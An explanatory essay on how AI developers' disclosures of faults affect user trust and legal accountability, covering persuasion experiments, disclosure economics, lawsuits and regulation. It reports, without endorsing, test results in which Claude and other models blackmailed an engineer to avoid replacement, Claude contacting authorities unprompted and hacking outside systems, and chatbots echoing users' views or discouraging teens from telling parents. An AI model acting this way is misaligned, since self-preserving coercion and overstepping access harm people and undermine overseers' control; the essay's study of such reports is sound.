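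Before talking to ChatGPT, one group read that its training data might bias it against their party's views. Republicans read that the data skewed left and Democrats that it skewed right, although both used the same model. A second group also read facts suggesting that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, favored the other party, and saw a photograph of him beside one of its leaders. A third group read only that AI systems may be biased despite efforts to make them balanced, and that they are "helpful tools rather than definitive sources of truth".

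| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | – |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| The same, with details about Altman | 0.86 | 28% |

The warning that didn't name a direction had no detectable effect. This seems to conflict with Orchinik and Rand's results, since their general warning didn't name a side either. The wording may explain the difference, because their warning described chatbots as possible manipulators, while this one described a flaw that companies were already trying to fix. The experiments also used different subjects and different chatbot instructions, so this is only a guess.

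None of these political experiments measured a model's actual slant and gave users the result. *GLEaN* (2026) comes closer, showing people the biases of an image generator. Afterward, they were less inclined to believe that AI treats groups equally, and they trusted AI outputs less. But a drop in trust doesn't show that they could correct for the bias.

### Correcting by the right amount

Whether halving a chatbot's influence protects people depends on how far they should have moved. People moved 12.6 points without disclosure and 6.3 points when the chatbot's aim was disclosed. If a fair conversation about one of the British proposals would have raised support by 3 points, disclosure reduced the excess from 9.6 points to 3.3. If a fair conversation would have raised support by 10 points, people moved 2.6 points too far without disclosure and 3.7 points too little with it, so disclosure made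 the error larger. The experiment had no balanced chatbot for comparison, so nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

An automated check rated 95.7% of the chatbot's 12,681 factual claims as accurate, so people who discounted what it told them were mostly discounting true statements. That can still be reasonable, just as a juror who has heard only the prosecution should hold back even if every witness was honest. But discounting also protects opinions that should change. In Orchinik and Rand's experiments, the chatbot argued against the person's existing view unless that view was near the middle of the scale, so people who resisted it largely kept the views they already had.

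DiGiuseppe and Robison's result looks more like overcorrection. If the economists are right, the warnings left people with more mistaken beliefs than they would have had without them. Some caution towards a chatbot told to persuade is reasonable, but people couldn't judge from the party warning whether this particular argument was sound. Readers from both parties discounted the same model for opposite reasons. A disclosure of bias can also be slanted even when it is accurate, since the details about Altman were all true, yet the researchers could select them to make him look like a supporter of either side.

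People could also correct in the wrong direction. A developer might truthfully report that its model leans left on average, but individual answers can differ from the average, and chatbots tend to echo users' stated views. A conservative who has told the chatbot her politics may be getting answers that lean right. If she adjusts them for a leftward lean, she ends up further from a fair view than if she had never read the disclosure.

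A user who knows the direction and size of a chatbot's slant still lacks the facts it left out. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models should include several perspectives in their answers, or ask questions before taking the user's side. For the question about rent control, adding a sixth fact, in favor of rent control, would probably help the user more than a warning that the other five were selective.

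## Does candor raise or lower trust in the company behind the model?

When a developer publishes a fault in its model, readers may trust the model less but the developer more. A lawyer who reads that a chatbot invents legal citations has less reason to trust it, but she may think better of the company for looking for the problem and reporting it. Willison reacted roughly this way to OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o episode. He preferred the longer account to the first one, even though the longer one admitted to more mistakes.

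### What an admission tells people

Admitting a fault is evidence that a company is honest if dishonest companies are less likely to do it. Suppose a reader thinks that half of all AI companies are honest, that honest ones publish a serious fault 80% of the time, and that dishonest ones do so 20% of the time. Among 100 companies with such a fault, she would expect 40 honest ones and 10 dishonest ones to publish it. So when a company publishes one, she should raise her estimate of the chance that it is honest from 50% to 80%.

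A reader can't judge a company's honesty from a disclosure that honest and dishonest companies publish equally often. The main chatbots carry almost the same warning about possible mistakes, so the warning doesn't help her tell the companies apart. Many of the risk disclosures in a share prospectus don't help either, because the law requires companies to make them.

An admission is also stronger evidence of honesty when it hurts the company. A high error rate on drug labels is simply embarrassing, whereas a warning that a model may be too powerful to control is partly an advertisement, since customers and investors want powerful models.

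However, a disclosed fault is still a reason for distrust, and how strong a reason depends on what the reader expected. If a company discloses that its chatbot invents one citation in ten, readers who assumed one in five will be reassured, and readers who assumed it never invents any will be alarmed. In the experiment by Zhou and colleagues, the people who knew least about language models trusted them most, so candor may lower trust most among a company's least informed customers.

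### Can disclosure make the speaker less careful?

Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested whether advisers behave worse once they have disclosed a conflict of interest. People estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw briefly from a distance, with suggestions from advisers who could examine it up close. The researchers paid the estimators for accuracy but paid some advisers more when the estimates came out high.

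Advisers without a conflict of interest suggested about $16 on average. Advisers with a conflict suggested about $20 when the estimators didn't know about it and about $24 when they did. The estimators who knew discounted the advice, but not enough to offset the extra exaggeration, so disclosure left them worse off.

According to Cain and colleagues, advisers exaggerate after disclosing a conflict of interest because they feel morally licensed to push their own interest and because they expect people to discount their advice. A follow-up, *When Sunlight Fails to Disinfect* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2011), examined both mechanisms and found a remedy in showing people the biased advice directly beside unbiased advice. For an AI company's risk report, the equivalent would be an outside assessment such as METR's.

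Other researchers dispute how far these results apply to real advisers, who can lose their reputation or their license. Cain and Banker (2020), in *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?*, reply that the experiments in which disclosure worked well were often the unrealistic ones, because they made it obvious that the adviser was deliberately lying. Deck and Tracy, in *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, ran a version of these experiments with coin jars, in which advisers had a reputation to protect. They conclude that mandatory disclosure can still make matters worse, and that it may be unnecessary where advisers compete for clients.

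AI developers seem unlikely to exaggerate strategically, because they compete for clients and don't compose each answer after seeing which warning the user got. Moral license is easier to imagine. Staff at a company that has told everyone to check important information may feel that mistakes are now the users' responsibility, and that another month of testing isn't worth the delay. But nobody seems to have studied whether developers think this way, and a company that publishes detailed error rates may well feel more pressure to improve them.

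### Why silence should count as bad news

Around 1980, economists including Oliver Hart and Paul Milgrom worked out why a firm that says nothing about its quality should look bad to buyers. Suppose firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each firm knows its own quality, can either prove it or keep quiet, and wants buyers to think as well of it as possible.

If firms' quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100 and none of them discloses it, buyers assume that each firm is average, at 50. Any firm above 50 then gains by disclosing. Once those firms have done so, buyers put the silent ones at 25, so the firms between 25 and 50 disclose too. Buyers then put the rest at 12.5, and this continues until every firm except the worst has a reason to disclose. Economists call this unraveling. If it worked for chatbots, no law would have to make developers publish their error rates, since customers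 would assume the worst about any developer that didn't.

The argument needs disclosure to be cheap. Suppose that publishing costs a firm the equivalent of *k* points of quality, perhaps in lawsuits and bad headlines. Unraveling now stops at some quality *t*, where a firm does equally well either way. The silent firms range from 0 to *t*, so buyers put them at *t*/2, and

*t* − *k* = *t*/2, which gives *t* = 2*k*

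If disclosure costs 10 points, all firms below 20 stay silent, but if it costs 30, all firms below 60 stay silent, so silence is no longer a sign of anything very bad.

Buyers also have to be attentive. If a share *s* of them never wonder why a firm is silent and go on assuming 50, then even with free disclosure the cutoff is

*t* = 50*s* + (1 − *s*)*t*/2, which gives *t* = 100*s*/(1 + *s*)

Firms scoring below 20 stay silent if a quarter of buyers are inattentive, and the cutoff rises to about 33 if half are. The inattentive buyers overrate the silent firms.

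Finally, buyers must be able to check what firms tell them, or every firm would claim to be excellent. Anyone can test a released chatbot, but users can't check a company's account of its internal tests. Developers also choose different tests, so buyers have no single scale for comparison. It isn't surprising, then, that unraveling hasn't happened and that companies' transparency scores fell in 2025.

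Even in a laboratory that meets the conditions, people are not skeptical enough when information is withheld. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), one player received a secret number from 1 to 5 and could either reveal it truthfully or say nothing. That player earned more if a second player guessed high, while the second player earned more for guessing accurately. The first players revealed high numbers and withheld low ones, and many of the second players guessed too high when the number was withheld. On average, the first players predicted this correctly, so it made sense for them to withhold low numbers.

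Jin and colleagues found this excess trust when players did not get repeated feedback on their guesses. Chatbot users often get none, because they never learn whether an answer was wrong. Each player also knew that someone had chosen to stay silent, whereas chatbot users get no sign that a hallucination rate is missing. A column on VoxEU, a site where economists summarize their research, concludes that policymakers should help customers "understand the sound of silence". For chatbots, that could mean a public table with a visible gap for each missing figure.

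### The nearest experiments

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that directly varies a developer's candor. Such an experiment could show a company's own account of a fault to only some participants, then ask all of them how much they trust the company. The cards that Zhou and colleagues tested came from the researchers, not from a company. Two other lines of research come closer to such an experiment in some respects.

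The first concerns people who admit that they used AI in their work. In 13 experiments published in 2025, Schilke and Reimann consistently found that people trusted someone less after that person disclosed using AI. In *How Does AI Disclosure Shape Trust?* (2026), they try to explain this loss of trust through written interviews and another experiment. In one of their examples, a human resources manager tells her team that she used ChatGPT to shortlist job candidates. Her colleagues may think that this isn't how people normally do the job, that she is avoiding the effort, and that the choices aren't really hers. In the experiment, these three doubts together accounted for the fall in trust.

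None of the three carries over well to a developer that discloses its model's limits. OpenAI is openly an AI company, so disclosing those limits doesn't suggest that it avoided work people expected a human to do. Testing a product and reporting its faults takes work, and people expect a careful manufacturer to do it. If Schilke and Reimann are right about the mechanism, a developer's candor could raise trust for the same reasons that the manager's candor lowers it. It is therefore a mistake to cite their finding as proof that transparency backfires for AI companies.

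In the 2025 experiments, trust fell further when a third party exposed the use of AI than when the person admitted it. This result seems relevant to companies because it gives a developer that expects outsiders to find a fault anyway a selfish reason to announce it first. If the developer thinks exposure would reduce trust twice as much as an admission, then admitting the fault loses less trust on average whenever the chance of exposure is above one half. That chance may be much lower for a fault that only the developer can detect.

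The second line of research involves customer service chatbots. In *Resolving the Chatbot Disclosure Dilemma*, Mozafari, Weiger and Hammerschmidt (2021) found that people trusted a service agent less when it revealed that it was a bot. Adding information about the bot's strengths or weaknesses offset this loss of trust.

That is the closest thing to direct evidence that admitting a weakness can help. But the admission made up for a loss caused by the word "chatbot", and ChatGPT's users already know they are talking to one. Information about strengths also worked, so people may have been responding to a fuller explanation rather than to frankness. Mozafari and colleagues also found, in two experiments with imagined customer service situations, that revealing the bot could help or hurt customer retention, depending on the kind of service. There is probably no single rule that holds for all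 companies and all faults.

### Blackmail in a test

In May 2025 Anthropic disclosed in its system card for Claude Opus 4 that the model had often resorted to blackmail in a test. Claude was working as an assistant at a fictional company, where it read emails implying that the company would soon replace it with another AI and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. Even when the emails said that the replacement shared its values, Claude threatened to reveal the affair in 84% of runs. Anthropic explained that it had designed the scenario to leave the model little choice except to blackmail the engineer or accept replacement, and that Claude preferred milder means, such as pleading with managers, when it had them.

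The BBC, TechCrunch and many other outlets put the blackmail in their headlines. A month later, Anthropic published similar tests of 16 models from several developers. In one version, Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash each used blackmail in 96% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta each did so in 80%. The first headlines were about Claude because Anthropic had looked for the behavior and published what it found. A reader who concluded in May that Claude was more dangerous than its rivals made the same mistake as the generous players in the laboratory.

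Another finding in the same card caused more anger among software developers. Anthropic reported that Claude, if given broad powers and told to act boldly, might contact the police or journalists about a user who seemed to be doing something seriously wrong. Some critics mistook this behavior, which testers had observed, for a feature Anthropic had designed. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher who had described it on social media, deleted his post and said that people were taking it out of context. Reactions like this can discourage candor, since the next researcher with an awkward result may decide to leave it deep in the card and not publicize it.

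These reactions don't establish that the company lost trust overall. Journalists and angry programmers are not a representative sample of the public, and some people who read the card admired Anthropic for publishing it. Anthropic also said that its annualized revenue rose from about $1 billion at the start of 2025 to more than $5 billion by August. That growth is evidence that customers relied on its products, but people can rely on a product without trusting the company that makes it.

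### "Not a safe AI company"

The second case is more serious because the critics included many people who had been on Anthropic's side. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, a coalition organized by the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*, which declares that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Its central charge is that Anthropic is racing to be the first to achieve recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, even though the company warns that this could concentrate power and escape human control.

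The signers include the psychologist Steven Pinker, the computer scientist Judea Pearl and Oliver Hart, one of the economists behind the argument about silence. *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026) notes that AI safety researchers signed alongside accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. There were more than 1,000 signatures by November 24, according to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the newsletter of the organization that led the campaign.

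At first sight, Anthropic seems to be suffering for its honesty. Its rivals are in the same race, even according to the statement, but Anthropic has described the danger most insistently, and the critics used its own words against it. A company that had kept quiet would have been harder to accuse of hypocrisy.

But the signers object to the gap between what Anthropic discloses and what it does. They accuse it of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public. Constantin lists three charges from the organizers' announcement. Two have little to do with candor: that in February the company dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, and that it lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. The third is that it warns about self-improving AI while presenting it to investors as a core advantage. If the company had acted as its critics want, the same warnings would presumably have counted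 in its favor.

Some critics also think that Anthropic isn't candid enough. One is Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and signed the statement. In *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026), he complains that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, changed the subject when the journalist Anderson Cooper asked him in a September interview whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. Soares also argues that anyone who builds such a technology must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to make building it necessary.

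Critics like Soares are alarmed because they believe Anthropic's warnings, but they distrust the company's judgment or motives. A survey question about "trust in Anthropic" would combine these attitudes into one low score, even though the disclosures worked as warnings.

Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it license to favor its business aggressively. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, similarly warned of a company that "convinces itself its own dominance is the greater good". This is a plausible worry about any organization with a mission, but it only loosely resembles the moral license of the coin jar advisers, who felt free to exaggerate because they had disclosed a conflict of interest. The license Thompson describes comes from the company's opinion of itself, which it could hold without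 publishing anything.

### Anthropic's answer

Anthropic defends itself by arguing that a responsible company has to be among the leaders to influence the others. A spokesperson told Nolan (*Inside Anthropic's culture clash*, 2026) that Anthropic has tried to create "a race to the top on safety", in which companies compete to be careful, and that it remains true to its vision.

Amodei had made the case in more detail in October, before the statement appeared. He was replying to Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, who had asked why anyone should trust Anthropic after someone leaked a draft bill it had privately circulated to lawmakers. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces the reply, in which Amodei lists steps that helped safety and lost Anthropic money or political favor, such as supporting SB 53 (a California law on advanced AI), blocking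 many biology requests, delaying the release of its model Mythos, refusing to sell to companies based in China, and publishing extensive reports and system cards.

Acts that hurt a company are the right kind of evidence that it cares about safety, because a company that was only pretending would avoid most of them. Mowshowitz agrees that the company made substantial sacrifices but suspects that other considerations forced several of them. Refusing to sell in China, for example, is weaker evidence if the government would soon have demanded it anyway. Publishing the reports and cards, at least, visibly harms the company, as the blackmail headlines showed.

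Amodei also accepted that Anthropic could have handled some things better, including a letter to Congress about incidents in which Claude had hacked strangers' systems. The company wrote that these were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration" of its tests, and later retreated from that account. An admission that minimizes the fault probably earns little credit for honesty, and correcting it in public draws attention to the fault again. The draft bill did similar damage because people learned of it from a leak.

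Expert graders have rated Anthropic higher than its critics' statement would suggest. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic tops 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that the company came first among nine developers in a ranking by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, and led in five of six categories. The graders use public data and what the companies tell them, and one category is information sharing, so a silent company gives them little to reward. They are as attentive as the argument about silence requires buyers to be. But the winning grade was only a C+, and Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement against Anthropic, which is compatible with the ranking if even the best of the nine isn't safe.

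Candor did not deter investors either. Anthropic warned in its prospectus that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and still raised more than $81 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, in what Hiscott and Hendrycks call the largest share offering ever. But people may buy shares in a company they distrust if they expect it to make money. Anthropic seems to regard its openness about risk as a commercial liability. It told investors that its stance could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety*).

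### What polls can and can't tell

The general public doesn't think highly of AI companies. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found in July that voters in closely fought congressional districts disliked AI companies and their leaders and thought they had too much influence on lawmakers. Euronews' *AI has failed to win people's trust* (2026) reported in August that people trusted the makers of AI even less than AI itself. Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026) reports that 64% of Americans told the pollster AP-NORC in October that AI was developing too fast. Someone could hold that view and still trust a particular company, though.

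The polls can't show whether talk of blackmail and catastrophe caused this or secrecy did. Most people have never read a system card, and they form opinions of AI companies from news about jobs, electricity prices and billionaires. Pollsters also tend to ask about the industry as a whole. In November, YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders of major AI companies?* (2026) used a single question for all of those leaders, so respondents had to give one answer for the heads of Anthropic and xAI, although the two companies differ greatly in how much they disclose.

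Asking about trust in each company separately would be of limited help, because Anthropic and xAI differ in their products, their customers and the fame of their founders. Any of these differences could explain a gap in trust.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. In Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump's Handling* (2026), 46% of Americans viewed AI favorably and 45% unfavorably in early October, compared with 42% and 51% a month before. Net favorability rose by 10 points in a month when people were hearing both good and bad news about AI, and some of the change may be sampling error. A pollster could detect the effect of one disclosure against swings like that only if the effect was large and there was little other news that week. The critics' statement came out on November 18, the day before a record share offering, so polls of trust in Anthropic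 taken before and after the statement would also have picked up the effects of the offering.

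## Can disclosure be used to hold developers to account?

Admitting faults may raise or lower trust in a company, but the company is accountable only if someone can check what it says and impose consequences. Courts and regulators can do both. Laws can require developers to disclose. In a lawsuit, a developer can cite its warnings as a defense and the people suing it can use its disclosures as evidence, so the same warning can help the company on one point and hurt it on another.

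### Walters v. OpenAI

The best-known American case began when Frederick Riehl, a journalist, asked ChatGPT to summarize a real lawsuit involving the Second Amendment Foundation, a gun rights group. After several failed attempts, ChatGPT invented a summary in which the radio host Mark Walters stood accused of embezzling the foundation's money. Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia. On May 19, 2025, Judge Tracie Cason ruled for OpenAI without a trial, giving three independent reasons:

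- **No statement of fact.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the summary as fact without trying to verify it.
- **No fault.** Walters had not shown that OpenAI was negligent. As a public figure he also had to prove "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, and he had not done that either.
- **No damages.** Walters conceded that the summary had caused him no actual harm, and he had not made the request for a retraction that he needed in order to claim punitive damages.

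Two of these reasons relied partly on OpenAI's warnings. According to the order, as quoted on Eric Goldman's blog in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, Riehl knew from experience that ChatGPT could give "flat-out fictional responses" and had seen repeated disclaimers. The judge also cited the warnings, along with OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, as evidence that the company had not acted with malice. Gibson Dunn, one of the law firms that represented OpenAI, treats the warnings as evidence against negligence too, saying that the company "goes to great effort to warn users".

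Walters had tried to use the warnings against OpenAI. Law360's *Talk Show Host Says OpenAI Can't Duck Ga. Defamation Suit* quotes his argument that it was hard to imagine a defendant who had shown "more awareness that it was circulating false information". The judge rejected his related claim that OpenAI was negligent to release ChatGPT knowing it would hallucinate. She reasoned that such a rule would make a developer liable for every mistake, however careful it had been. This seems right, since knowing that some answers will be false is different from knowing that a particular one is. A newspaper that prints corrections every week similarly knows that its next issue will probably contain an error, but not which statement will be wrong.

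### Why the ruling is narrow

Riehl was an unusually well-informed reader. He sat on the foundation's board, and Walters was one of its media spokespeople. Riehl knew the lawsuit was newer than the information in his version of ChatGPT, and within 90 minutes he had established that the accusation was false. A reader without this knowledge might have believed the summary and repeated it to Walters's employer. OpenAI would then have found it harder to argue that nobody could take the output as fact, and Walters might have had real losses to claim for.

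Goldman, a law professor, thinks the case was so weak that it offers only limited guidance. He points out that if disclaimers are enough to defeat a defamation claim, "this litigation genre is moot". He also sees a problem with judging OpenAI by industry standards, because a company that large more or less sets them and will probably always meet them.

Another difficulty is that the warning goes to the reader, while the damage falls on the person the chatbot describes. The notice could protect Walters only by making readers doubt the accusation, and general warnings have had little effect on what people believe. The judge could still rule as she did because the legal test is what a reasonable reader would do, and real readers may be less careful.

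A year after the ruling, the lawyer Nataly Tedone wrote on Inforrm, a media law blog, that it was unclear whether courts would keep giving disclaimers so much weight. As people come to trust chatbots and use them at work, it gets harder to argue that a reasonable user would doubt the answer. She thinks clear trends may take time to emerge in different countries. She adds that a claim like Walters's might fail in England for another reason, because the claimant must show serious harm to his reputation and the only person who read the story did not believe it.

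### When the right answer was a click away

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a customer lost money after believing the airline's chatbot. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, and Moffatt used the chatbot while looking for flights. It answered that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the date on their ticket. The answer linked to a page stating that customers could not claim the fare after traveling. Moffatt bought two tickets for $1,630.36 and applied within the 90 days, but Air Canada refused the discount.

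In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued before the Civil Resolution Tribunal that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot said and that the correct rule was elsewhere on its website. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took the first argument to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". On the second, he wrote that the airline had not explained why customers should have to check one part of its website against another. He found that Moffatt had reasonably relied on the chatbot and awarded $650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what the bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges.

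Rivers based that sum on a fare of about $380 each way, which Moffatt said an employee had quoted. Air Canada denied this in general terms but did not produce its actual fares. The tribunal may assume that a party withheld evidence because it would not have helped its case, so Rivers accepted Moffatt's figure. Economists expected attentive buyers to reason the same way about a seller's silence, and a tribunal can do so more consistently than most customers do.

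The two decisions are consistent. Moffatt paid full fare because he believed the answer he was given, whereas Riehl doubted his and lost nothing. The claims were also different, since the Georgia judge applied defamation law and Moffatt claimed negligent misrepresentation, under which a business must take reasonable care that what it tells customers is accurate. An airline can meet that duty more easily because it only has to get its own policies right, while OpenAI would have to take the same care over every subject ChatGPT discusses.

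*Moffatt* doesn't settle whether a warning would have protected Air Canada from liability. The decision mentions no notice that the chatbot could make mistakes, and the airline failed to supply the contract terms it wanted to rely on. It was also a small claims case against a company that used a chatbot, and Air Canada gave no information about the kind of chatbot. Still, Blanchard and colleagues take the case to suggest that warning of possible errors gives an organization only limited protection. Since a link to the correct rule didn't excuse the mistake, a general warning about mistakes may not either.

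### Italy orders better banners

Regulators can act before anyone has lost money. Italy's competition authority, the AGCM, investigated three chatbot companies for telling users too little about hallucinations: DeepSeek of China, Mistral of France, and Scaleup, the company behind Nova AI. It treated this as a possible unfair commercial practice under Italy's consumer code.

The AGCM accepted changes offered by all three companies and closed the cases without finding that any of them had broken the law. It decided the DeepSeek case on December 16, 2025, and the Mistral case on February 17, 2026, then announced all three closures on April 30, 2026, in *The Italian Competition Authority secures transparent information on “hallucination” risks*. The commitments are binding. If DeepSeek or Mistral breaks them, the AGCM can fine the company between €10,000 and €10 million, and it can suspend the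 company's business for up to 30 days for repeated breaches.

| | DeepSeek | Mistral |
|---|---|---|
| New notice under the chat box (translated) | "Always verify the accuracy of the responses, which may contain inaccuracies" | "Le Chat can make mistakes. Check the answers. Learn more" |
| Time to make the changes | 90 days | Four months to translate its website; the rest was already in place |
| Time to report back to the AGCM | 120 days | 120 days |

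DeepSeek's old notice read "Generated by AI, for reference only" and appeared in English even when the user wrote in Italian. The new notice is in Italian, begins by stating that AI generated the content, and links to translated terms of use that explain hallucinations more fully (AGCM, 2025). A similar notice appears on the registration page. DeepSeek also promised to add an extra notice to answers on sensitive subjects such as medicine, law and finance, telling the user to check the answer's accuracy.

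Mistral shortened its notice on the app to "Possible errors in answers. Learn more" to save space. It had argued that it needed no new notice because everyone knows that AI systems hallucinate and its help center already had a page about this. It also claimed that Italian consumer law didn't apply before May 29, 2025, when it began actively promoting its chatbot in Italy with the phone company Iliad. Scaleup also had to make clear that Nova AI gives people access to several other companies' chatbots and doesn't combine or process their answers.

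The AGCM also had to defend its right to hear the DeepSeek and Mistral cases. Italy's communications regulator, AGCom, argued that the chatbots work like search engines and fall under the EU's Digital Services Act, which AGCom enforces. To show the difference, the AGCM typed "Ciao, come stai?" ("Hi, how are you?") into Google and got results about a song by Dalida, whereas the chatbots answered that they were well and asked how the user was. AGCom has reserved the right to bring its own cases, so it isn't settled which regulator a developer in Italy must answer to.

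### Does the remedy fit the evidence?

The AGCM called the new notices effective because of their wording, language and prominence and their links to fuller information. It particularly approved of the word "always" in DeepSeek's notice. But its decisions cite no test of whether users notice the banners or catch more errors because of them. DeepSeek proposed its own wording. Mistral's notice is almost the same as the ChatGPT notice that barely changed medical students' diagnoses.

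The remedy makes more sense if the aim is to inform people. AGCM (2026) wrote that the measures would let consumers make an informed choice about whether, when and how to use the service. An Italian who couldn't read DeepSeek's old notice benefits from one she can read, even if most users ignore it. Mistral may be right that many people already know about hallucinations. If so, the notice mainly helps newcomers who don't.

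DeepSeek's notice on sensitive subjects is closer to what the experiments support, since it appears only where an error could do most harm. It is also an exception to the decline in medical disclaimers that Sharma and colleagues measured. But it doesn't identify which medical or legal statements tend to be wrong. An Italian patient who reads it still doesn't know whether to check the name of the drug, the dose or the side effects.

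DeepSeek's most useful commitment may be its promise to reduce hallucinations, not just warn users about them. It said it would filter its training data, train its models on specialized questions and answers, and give them access to current, authoritative sources. The AGCM praised this for addressing the cause of the problem, while accepting that no current technique can eliminate hallucinations. But the decision sets no target error rate, so it will be difficult to tell whether DeepSeek has kept its promise.

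Both companies have to report that they have made the changes. The AGCM could also have asked them to test whether the changes worked, for example by showing the old and new notices to different groups of users along with some wrong answers. That would cost little compared with training a model. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, points out that the DeepSeek decision doesn't bind other companies but shows them what the AGCM considers effective. If so, other developers have a reason to copy a banner that nobody has shown to work.

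### What the EU, California and Washington require

Italy was applying general consumer law. The EU, California and the US government have also written disclosure rules specifically for AI.

Under the EU's AI Act, developers of general-purpose models must document how they trained and tested each model and give regulators that documentation on request. They must also give businesses that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the duties to regulators and businesses. These duties began on August 2, 2025, for new models, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The labeling rule in Article 50 doesn't require developers to disclose errors.

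As enacted, California's SB 53 took effect on January 1, 2026, and covers developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These larger developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model helping someone kill more than 50 people. When they release a new model, they must also publish a summary of their risk assessments, including how far outside evaluators were involved. They must report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, usually within 15 days. The law also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the developer made them in good faith and they were reasonable in the circumstances.

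The US government's rules apply to companies that sell it AI. President Trump's order on political bias in chatbots requires models bought by federal agencies to be truthful, to acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory, and to be ideologically neutral. A December 2025 memo from the White House budget office on "unbiased AI principles" explains how agencies should put these requirements into contracts. Agencies must obtain at least an acceptable use policy, a model or system card or similar document, guidance for users and a way for users to report bad answers. They can also ask for more, such as bias test results. The memo gave agencies until March 11, 2026, to update their purchasing rules.

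| Rule | Who receives information about limits | Main penalty for a false disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | Regulators on request; businesses that build on the model | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | The public and the state, on catastrophic risks | Up to $1 million per violation |
| US procurement memo | Federal agencies that buy the model | Loss of the contract and the cost of removing the model |

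A seller that knowingly lies to the government to get paid may also face a suit under the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover three times its losses.

The EU's penalties can be much larger than SB 53's. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million is at most 0.2% of a company's annual revenue, because the penalty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. The EU's two limits are equal for a company with €500 million in turnover, and above that the 3% limit applies. A company with €10 billion in turnover could be fined up to €300 million.

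None of these rules makes a developer tell ordinary users how often its chatbot gets things wrong. Under the AI Act, developers give information about limitations to regulators and business customers, which could widen the existing gap between what businesses and consumers learn. SB 53 requires developers to inform the public about catastrophic risks, but a developer could comply fully without publishing how often its chatbot invents a citation. The federal memo comes closest to covering errors, bias and uncertainty together, but it applies to only one customer, the federal government, which also defines neutrality. Trump's order lets a seller comply by disclosing the ideological judgments it has built into a model, for example by sharing the system prompt or test results. That is a sensible use of disclosure, because agencies can compare the documents with the model's answers.

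### Eight attorneys general sue OpenAI

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the states coordinated the suits and share lawyers, and that long passages of the suits are identical. The states mainly allege that OpenAI made unfounded claims of safety, especially to parents, when its products were harmful. They also object to a more general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable".

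The states say ChatGPT has given dangerous medical advice, encouraged delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also mention less dramatic harms, such as bad tax advice and damage to people's critical thinking. Arizona said that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from telling their parents (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). The states seek financial penalties and court-ordered safeguards (Scripps News, 2026, *OpenAI faces lawsuits from 8 states over ChatGPT's impact on children*).

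In a statement reproduced in *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take breaks, and that "no system can be perfect". It wants to work with the states on rules for the whole industry. It told Levy that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that teenagers spend less than 15 minutes a day on it on average. These figures may be accurate, but they don't refute the charge, because a teenager in a crisis could be harmed in one bad conversation.

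Disclosures can help both sides in a case about deception. OpenAI can cite its system cards, help pages and warnings to show that it didn't hide ChatGPT's faults, and the states can cite them to show that the company knew about those faults while reassuring parents. The states already cite OpenAI's admissions about an incident involving Hugging Face to support their claims about AI agents that commit computer crimes. Iowa has added a separate count over how OpenAI tests such agents. The states also rely on whistleblowers, who they say warned the company about dangers it failed to address.

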